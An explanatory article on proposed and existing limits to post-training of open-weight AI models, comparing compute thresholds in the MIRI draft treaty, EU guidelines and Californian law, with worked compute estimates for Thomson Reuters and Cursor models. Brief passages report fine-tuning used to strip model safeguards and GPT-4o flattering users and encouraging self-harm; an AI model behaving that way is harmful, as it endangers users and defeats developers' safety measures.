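# Limits on post-training of open-weight AI models and on commercial fine-tuning services

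## Released weights, post-training and research limits

Limits on post-training are proposed rules on how much further people may train an existing AI model. Post-training is any training after a model's first and largest round. The company that built a model uses it to turn the raw model into a product, and outsiders use it to adapt models that others made. For example, a hospital might train a model further on its own scans, and a hobbyist might train one to stop refusing certain requests. The limits come up mainly in proposals to halt or slow the most advanced AI by capping the computing power anyone may use for training. It is easier to see how such a cap would apply to a company training a new model from scratch in a large data centre than to the many people who modify finished models.

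How hard it is to limit post-training depends a good deal on who holds the model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The maker of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own machines and sells access. Calling open-weight models "open source", as people often do, overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can change the model but could not rebuild it.

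### How a model gets its abilities

Parameters are also called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights after each batch to slightly improve its next guess. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a low probability after "The capital of France is", the adjustment raises that probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

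Fine-tuning continues training after pre-training, using a smaller set of chosen examples. The Report illustrates this with a general model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. The model keeps most of what it learned in pre-training, and its answers shift towards the new examples.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns without examples to copy. It produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, a model might write twenty solutions to an algebra problem whose answer is 42 and be rewarded for those that end in 42. Over many such problems, it gets better at algebra. The method works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. For tasks where nothing can check the result, developers often use human preferences as the score. The Report finds that since January 2025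 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A rule that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing source of improvement.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so a common shortcut is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. The weights are stored in large tables, and the adapter represents the change to each table as the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 needs two tables of 4,096 by 16, or 131,072 numbers, which is less than 1% of that. A modifier (anyone who post-trains a model that somebody else made) can share just the adapter, and anyone with the same base model can attach it.

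Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, that the chips carry out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini took 3.7×10²² FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 4.9×10²⁴, roughly 130 times as many. Two runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability if one team has better methods or data, which causes much of the difficulty with compute caps.

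### Why nobody can take back released weights

A released model is a set of files. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a cheap external drive. Once someone has copied the weights, the developer can no longer control that copy.

A developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall released weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. A hosting site can stop offering a model, which makes it harder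 to find, but existing copies keep working and spreading.

Developers attach licences and safety training to the models they release, but both offer weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. Users have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to switch off their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can at best make this laborious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore argues that a developer weighing an open release has to consider the range of models that others might derive from it, whereas the seller of a closed model can concentrate on the one system it runs.

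People value these models for the same openness. Researchers outside the big companies could study DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model, because its weights were public, and a firm that hosts its own copy doesn't have to send data to anyone. Any limit on post-training would affect these users too.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9×10²⁴ FLOP, and many people already have copies of the model. This matters for a compute cap because anyone who modifies the model benefits from all of that training and needs compute only for the modification.

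### How far open models trail closed ones

How much capability a modifier inherits depends on how good the best open models are. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the gap between these and the best models of any kind using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

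The four-month lag is probably an underestimate. Epoch counted an open model as matching the older leader if it beat that model in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best systems.

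Later, narrower measurements mostly put open models around half a year behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the open model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models at hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was listing a lag of six to seven months in cyber for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

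It is unclear from these numbers whether the gap is closing. AISI saw it narrow in cyber, while Epoch's general index shows it slightly wider, but the two measure somewhat different things. AISI also cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Models that are half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch researchers reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, already published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

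### Why a cap on compute comes with limits on research

The most detailed plan for a cap is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Its four writers, who include Barnett, drafted it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The draft aims to hold off artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely, which the team thinks may take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set FLOP count, with a lower ceiling for post-training. It would also move large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites and restrict some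 research, but people could go on using existing models. No government has adopted the draft, and its writers concede that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 therefore sketches a gradual route that begins with joint commitments and modest exchanges of information.

Scher and colleagues themselves call their proposed research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They justify them by arguing that AI improves through both more computing and better methods, so limiting only one lets the other continue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress in methods in two ways, as a fall in the computing needed for a given level of capability and as a rise in capability on a given computing budget. Under a cap on computing, the rise in capability means the largest legal run yields a stronger model every year, and the fall in computing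 needed puts dangerous models within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a run at the cap *C* does after *t* years what a run of *C* × *g*ᵗ would have done at the start. A model that once needed *K* times the cap can therefore be trained legally after ln *K* / ln *g* years. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, 66 times the MIRI draft's overall cap. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, which gives 3.8 years for a model like GPT-5. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold, which gives 2.3 years. Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, and the top of that range gives about one year. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

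The 3.8-year estimate above assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate even if computing did not grow, which is its weak point. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by trying to account for an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with the main innovations of those years removed, singly and together, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale, even after adding gains reported in the wider literature. By their extrapolation, most of the rest came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. If they are right, a cap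 on computing would also slow the improvements in methods that could erode the cap, and the 3.8 years would lengthen.

I would not lean on this too heavily.

The experiments covered only pre-training and used models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than current ones. Post-training methods may depend on scale either less or more than pre-training methods do.

Scher and colleagues fear sudden jumps as well as steady progress. One of their examples is a method that makes much better use of fine-tuning operations, which could arrive with little warning. They also point to approaches outside deep learning that might need far less computing. A slower average rate of progress would resolve neither concern. A cap that has to last for years therefore seems to require some limit on research, though how strict that limit must be depends on the rate of progress under a cap,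 which nobody has measured.

### Three ways to post-train a model

Post-training takes place under very different conditions, and three cases cover most of it.

| Case | Who holds the weights | Whose chips do the training | Who can see the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, own chips | The modifier | The modifier's | The modifier alone |
| Open weights through a service | Anyone who wants them | The service's | The service |
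| Closed model at its vendor | The vendor | The vendor's or its cloud provider's | The vendor |

Suppose a graduate student downloads gpt-oss-120b and trains it on her laboratory's own chips. She doesn't need a company to run the training for her. To limit her work, a government would have to restrict the hardware, her methods or the student herself, or else have acted before OpenAI published the weights.

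A start-up without chips might send its examples to a fine-tuning service, a company that runs post-training jobs for customers on its own hardware, and ask it to train an open-weight model. The service is an identifiable firm that could count the FLOP used or refuse the customer. But the weights are public, so a refused customer can look for another service or rent chips directly. If the service hands over the tuned weights, the start-up can then run the model or train it further without the service.

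An insurer that fine-tunes a closed model sends its examples to the vendor and gets access to an altered version. The vendor keeps the weights and can inspect the fine-tuning, limit it, or withdraw the tuned model later. This control has gaps. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour used vendors' own fine-tuning interfaces.

Each case raises the questions of whether a limit on post-training would matter and whether anyone could enforce it. A limit matters if further training adds enough to an existing model that restricting it changes what people can do. This question is pressing under Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous system, which includes models that are harmless as released but that someone could modify into dangerous ones. A limit can be enforceable and still achieve little. For example, a vendor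 could apply one to every customer, but the customers it turned away might be able to get most of what they wanted from an open model half a year behind.

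## How existing and proposed rules count post-training

Existing and proposed rules measure post-training differently. The MIRI draft caps every post-training job at a fixed number of FLOP. The European Union compares the job's compute with the compute used to train the original model, and California uses the sum of the two. Only the MIRI draft would forbid any post-training. The European and Californian rules determine who has to keep records, publish reports and assess risks.

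### A fixed ceiling in the MIRI draft

Article II of the draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large automated searches for good training settings if they also update the model. Scher and colleagues use "post-training" in its usual sense, but also apply it to any training of an AI created before the agreement takes effect.

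With this addition, the draft counts further training of an old model as post-training, whatever method the modifier uses. Someone who downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on another few trillion words of web text could otherwise claim the higher limit for pre-training, since its developer did much the same thing in that stage.

Article IV then sets out what happens at each size of run.

| FLOP in the run | Training a new model | Post-training |
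|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

To get approval for a run, the government concerned would have to report it to the coalition's technical agency before it starts, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or ask for changes. They would also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the agency could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

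Under the draft, for example, a German hospital group that wanted to spend 5×10²² FLOP adapting an open model to its records would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. The agency's head could make this easier by granting an exemption, which the draft allows for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. Some exempt runs could go above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The United States and China could each veto an exemption.

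The draft sets a separate, lower limit on post-training because so many strong models already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which have public weights. They accept that no government could stop people from using these models, but think governments could stop large modifications, because those need a lot of computing and the draft would require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The 10²² FLOP threshold follows similar reasoning. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

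The 10²³ FLOP ceiling is harder to justify precisely. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study. The agency's head could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. The ceiling is tight for today's larger open models. It is about 2% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b and about 2.5% of the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1.

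Chips can work with numbers stored in 8, 16 or 32 bits, and they perform operations on shorter numbers faster. The draft counts either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The count for a modifier who performs 2×10²³ operations in 8-bit arithmetic is therefore 2×10²³, not the 16-bit equivalent of 10²³.

It is less precise about what counts as part of a run. Articles II and IV contain no rule for adding up successive jobs on the same model. They also do not specify how to treat computing that supports the training. In reinforcement learning, generating answers and running the grader that scores them can take a lot of chip time without changing any parameters.

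### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market. The Act mentions that such a model may be fine-tuned into a new one, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or large-scale risks. As a practical sign of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

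For gpt-oss-120b the line is about 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP, sixteen times the MIRI draft's ceiling. Often a modifier will not know what the original took to train. If the modifier cannot reasonably find out or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes one of two fixed numbers:

- About 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP if the original belongs to the Act's top category, models with "systemic risk". This is a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes that a model belongs there.
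- About 3.3×10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. This is a third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because it wanted to treat models of all sizes alike. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so training on the same thousand documents takes about ten times as much compute for a model with ten times the parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore be stricter for people who modify large models.

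The Commission's one-third threshold makes sense for deciding whether a model has changed enough to need its own paperwork, but it works less well as a guide to how capable the modified model is. A third of a small model's compute may produce a slightly better small model, while a third of a frontier model's compute is a very large training run. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and calls the test mainly forward-looking.

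The Commission has kept the duties for crossing the threshold fairly light. The new provider must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the data used in it, and publish a summary of that data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The new provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A company that meets these duties can use as much compute as it likes.

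Sometimes it is unclear who modified the model, as when an insurer tunes a closed model through its vendor's interface. The Commission decides case by case and says that control of the weights, which the vendor keeps, may be an important factor. If it treated the vendor as the modifier, the one-third test would not apply, because a provider's later work on its own model does not create a new model, however much compute it uses. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text states this limit explicitly.

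The Commission raised the compute threshold for modifiers before finalizing the guidelines. *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, put the draft threshold at about 3×10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the lowest figure in the final text. The one-third rule does not seem to have changed since then. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave it in April 2026 and described it as a high threshold that most fine-tuning would not reach.

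The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office had until then worked mainly through technical discussions with companies, and expected these discussions to intensify.

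### Counting the compute in a real job

In August 2026 the information company Thomson Reuters gave an unusually detailed account of how much compute it had used to modify open models. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe two models for legal, tax and journalistic work. They built Thomson-1.0-Large on Qwen3.5-397B and Thomson-1.0-Small on Qwen3.6-35B, both open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They updated all the weights and did not use adapters, and they calculated the compute with the formula in the EU guidelines:

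*C = N × L × H × U*

Here *N* is the number of chips and *L* is how long they ran, in seconds. *H* is the top speed of one chip in operations per second, and *U* is utilisation, the average fraction of that speed the chips actually reached. For example, the largest stage of Thomson-1.0-Large was continued pre-training, in which a model learns from more bulk text. It ran on 128 Nvidia B200 chips for 1,021,968 seconds, or almost twelve days. Each chip can perform 2.25×10¹⁵ operations per second, and the team put utilisation at 85%:

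128 × 1,021,968 × 2.25×10¹⁵ × 0.85 ≈ 2.5×10²³ FLOP

The team did the same for each stage and added up the results. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

| Stage | Thomson-1.0-Large | Thomson-1.0-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.50×10²³ | 8.33×10²² |
| Preference training | 5.4×10²¹ | 6.8×10²⁰ |
| Reinforcement learning 1: training | 3.76×10²² | 3.19×10²² |
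| Reinforcement learning 1: scoring answers | 5.8×10²¹ | 1.06×10²² |
| Reinforcement learning 2: training | 1.40×10²³ | 3.08×10²² |
| Reinforcement learning 2: scoring answers | 2.00×10²² | 5.6×10²¹ |
| **Total** | **4.60×10²³** | **1.63×10²³** |

Scoring answers has its own rows because the graders were language models. The team set aside 32 chips for them throughout each stage of reinforcement learning and counted those chips separately. The grading chips account for about 6% of the large model's total and 10% of the small one's. The share is higher for the small model because it used the same 32 chips for grading but had a smaller training cluster.

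EU rules don't clearly require developers to count the compute used to run graders. For systemic-risk models, the European Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out the compute used to *train* a grader, along with safety testing and failed experiments, but the Commission's list of exclusions doesn't include the compute used to *run* one. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, which arguably leaves graders out. Without graders, the Thomson totals would be about 4.3×10²³ and 1.5×10²³.

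Utilisation makes a bigger difference. Chips and hours are easy to count, but how hard the chips worked has to be estimated. Chen and colleagues measured utilisation while training the small model and applied the same figures to the large one. For the first stage of reinforcement learning they got 35%, give or take 16.5 percentage points. They also mention a simpler assumption of 30% throughout, which would have cut the large model's total by more than half.

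Assuming 30% utilisation would change the small model's result under the MIRI draft, which sets a ceiling of 10²³ operations. At full speed, its chips could have performed 2.85×10²³ operations. At 30% utilisation the total is about 8.6×10²², below the ceiling, but the measured figures give 1.63×10²³, well above it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is reasonable for deciding who has to file documents. A ban would need a stricter convention, such as counting every chip at its top speed, but that would overstate the compute of honest modifiers whose chips were often idle.

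*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions it reviews, including the EU and the United States, all rely on self-reported compute figures. None has an independent technical way to check these figures or whether a developer has used fine-tuning or distillation to get around a threshold. The MIRI draft's inspectors would fill part of this gap for the runs that governments declare.

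### How the rules would treat Thomson

Under the MIRI draft, Thomson-1.0-Large would be illegal under almost any way of counting, because its continued pre-training alone used two and a half times the permitted 10²³ FLOP. The small model's status is less clear, because its total is above the limit but its largest stage used only 8.3×10²² FLOP. If inspectors treated each stage as a separate run, the team could have trained the whole model legally, with approval for every stage except the preference training, which was small enough to need none. The definition of a training run does not settle whether stages should be counted separately or together.

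Chen and colleagues compare their totals with the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP line for systemic risk and conclude that the totals are far below it. But the EU's test for modifiers is a third of the original model's training compute, which they do not discuss. Thomson-1.0-Large would exceed that threshold only if Qwen3.5-397B had taken less than about 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Under the guidelines' second formula, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to roughly 13.5 trillion tokens. The Commission's examples, all much smaller language models, used between about 3 and 36 trillion. A recent flagship model probably used more than 13.5 trillion, so Thomson-1.0-Large probably falls below the one-third line.

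The result would be different under the fallbacks. If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, and the original was not a systemic-risk model, the threshold would be 3.3×10²² FLOP. Thomson-1.0-Large used about fourteen times that much and Thomson-1.0-Small about five times. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the threshold would be 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, and both models would be well below it. So whether Thomson Reuters has duties as a provider could depend on how much Alibaba has disclosed about the original model's training.

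### American thresholds

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes compute from the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification.

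A cumulative count makes no practical difference to someone working with gpt-oss-120b. The original training and a further job the size of Thomson-1.0-Large together come to about 5.4×10²⁴ operations, roughly 5% of the threshold. The count matters much more to a company that trains a model with just under 10²⁶ operations and then keeps improving it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). When it was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum contrasted its standard of harm with California's. The bill covered harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions.

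An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with modifiers more directly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) summarises its tests. The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a new model made by fine-tuning a covered one with at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the main one, close to the share the European Commission later chose, but the bill set it as an absolute number of operations. The bill would not have applied to anyone who modified a model below the main threshold, such as gpt-oss-120b, however much compute they used.

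An earlier version of SB 1047 would have covered models based on performance as well as compute. It included any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. This test would have reflected post-training improvements better than a FLOP count does, but the final bill dropped it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he described the main question as whether to regulate based on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks.

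### The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15%

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. They worried that a developer with a model just below the threshold could improve it through heavy fine-tuning and avoid the reporting that would apply to an equally capable model trained from scratch. They proposed counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute.

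Suppose a developer trained a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2×10²⁵. The fine-tuning is 22% of the original, so it would count, and the total of 1.1×10²⁶ would trigger the reporting duty. If the fine-tuning instead used 1.2×10²⁵ operations, or 13% of the original, none of it would count. The model's legal total would remain 9×10²⁵, although its real total was 1.02×10²⁶. The proposal leaves this small loophole to spare developers from reporting minor adjustments.

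The 15% figure comes from an estimate that fine-tuning starts to produce a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the initial training compute. This is weak support for a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that such estimates rest on experiments not designed to measure the effect. They also compare three families of fine-tuned models with the models they came from to show that fine-tuning can matter. One is Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematical text. In all three cases the fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute, so a 15% rule would not have counted it.

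All three families also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning in today's reasoning models. The proposal reflects the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model can already do, which Pistillo and Villalobos describe as generally accepted. If post-training has since become a larger source of general ability, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests, the significant gains may begin at a lower share.

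### Small and large base models

The table below applies the main rules to two base models. The smaller, an example from the European Commission, is a language model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3×10²³ FLOP to train. The larger is gpt-oss-120b, which took 4.9×10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Small base model | Large base model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap: 10²³ FLOP (MIRI draft) | Catches jobs above 77% of the original compute | Catches jobs above 2% | Big changes to small models; a series of smaller jobs, unless someone adds them up |
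| Relative line: one third (EU guidelines) | Catches jobs above 4.3×10²² FLOP | Catches jobs above 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP | Very large jobs on large models |
| Cumulative count: 10²⁶ operations (SB 53) | Catches jobs about 770 times the original | Catches jobs about 19 times the original | Nearly any change to a model that starts far below the line |

The MIRI draft's absolute cap and the European test's relative line allow the same amount of post-training for a base model trained with 3×10²³ FLOP, since a third of that is 10²³. The European test is stricter for smaller models, and the MIRI draft is stricter for larger ones. If the aim is to hold back the most capable systems, the absolute cap is the better fit, because a relative line lets a modifier add more compute to models that took more compute to train. However, the absolute cap also blocks ordinary commercial projects like Thomson-1.0-Large,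 which is meant for legal research and tax questions.

Some modifications use too little compute for any of these rules to apply. Before training Thomson-1.0-Large, Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-397B to follow different values, producing Snowdon-1.0-Large. The model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3. The retraining took 5.1×10²⁰ FLOP, or about 210 hours on a single B200 chip, which is a twentieth of the MIRI draft's exemption threshold.

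## What post-training adds to a released model, and at what cost

Thomson Reuters changed a model's political leanings with about 5×10²⁰ FLOP. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, used thousands of times as much to turn an open-weight model into one that competes with the best closed models at writing software. Whether a post-training cap would matter depends on what developers can change about a model with amounts of compute between these two.

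### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code in Cursor's own product. The launch post presented it as Cursor's model. Users then noticed references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

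Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for any one token, because a small routing component sends each token through only a few of the parallel blocks that make up much of the network. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other candidates, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on their knowledge of coding, their ability to keep track of a file through dozens of edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code.

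Cursor then trained the model in two stages. The first was continued pre-training on a large mix of data, mostly code. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, described this stage as close to pre-training in scale. He said the model was learning about software libraries and common patterns in code.

Reinforcement learning came next, on tasks set in copies of real codebases. Each attempt was a whole working session, in which the model might search files, run commands and edit code over dozens of steps. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cassano says the model learns to write code in the first stage and to write correct code in the second.

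The team tested the starting model and the finished one on three sets of tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own engineering tasks) | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs in several languages) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

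Kimi K2.5 has two scores on the public tests because results depend on the software that gives a model its tools. Composer 2 scored less than a point above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Cursor accepts that the two models perform similarly on that test. The gain on Terminal-Bench is 11 to 14 points, depending on which Kimi score is used.

The biggest gain, 25 points, came on CursorBench. Cursor built this test from its engineers' real sessions, partly because the public tests are unlike everyday work. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the SWE-bench tests, and comes with a much shorter description. But Cursor also trained Composer 2 in the same software it uses for CursorBench, which gives the model an advantage over its rivals. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored between two leading closed models of the time, Anthropic's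 Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). GPT-5.4 also scored higher than Composer 2 on both public tests.

Cursor's results don't include a score for the model between the two stages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from each. In a smaller experiment, the team gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B, another open model, different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. This suggests that a limit on either stage would reduce what a modifier gains from the other.

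### Estimating the size of the run

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Taken literally, this means Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model. Converting this ratio into FLOP requires an estimate of the base model's training compute.

The European Commission's formula multiplies six by the active parameters and by the training tokens. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's team reports that it had trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15 trillion text tokens, then made K2.5 by training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. Each run therefore comes to

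6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 1.5×10¹³ ≈ 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP

and the two together to about 5.8×10²⁴. Three times that is 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP for Cursor's share. If Robinson was counting only the second run as the base, Cursor's share halves to 8.6×10²⁴.

The larger figure looks more likely. AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that Cursor published for the next version of the model, in which Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 are separate slices of equal size, matching the token counts. But this is a second-hand description of a chart about a different model, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Robinson's statement as a quarter of the pre-training, which would mean reinforcement learning came in addition.

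The true number may be lower. By the same formula, 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train on about 90 trillion tokens, six times the data used for Kimi K2, which is a lot for a company with, in Cassano's words, "tens of thousands of GPUs, not millions". Cursor may have measured its share in chip time, and judging by the Thomson Reuters figures, chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. If Cursor's chips worked at half the rate of Moonshot's, its FLOP count would also halve. The plausible range is then about 4×10²⁴ to 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP.

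At the top of that range, the work would take about 16 million chip-hours on H100s running at 30% of full speed, which would cost $32 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At the bottom, it would cost around $8 million.

The next table compares the top estimate with the rules from the previous section. It includes Composer 2.5, the successor that Cursor released in May 2026.

| Rule | Line | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
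|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's post-training cap | 10²³ FLOP | About 170 times the cap | About 330 times the cap |
| EU test for modifiers | One third of the base's compute | 9 times the line | 17 times the line |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations in total | 23% of the line | 38% of the line |

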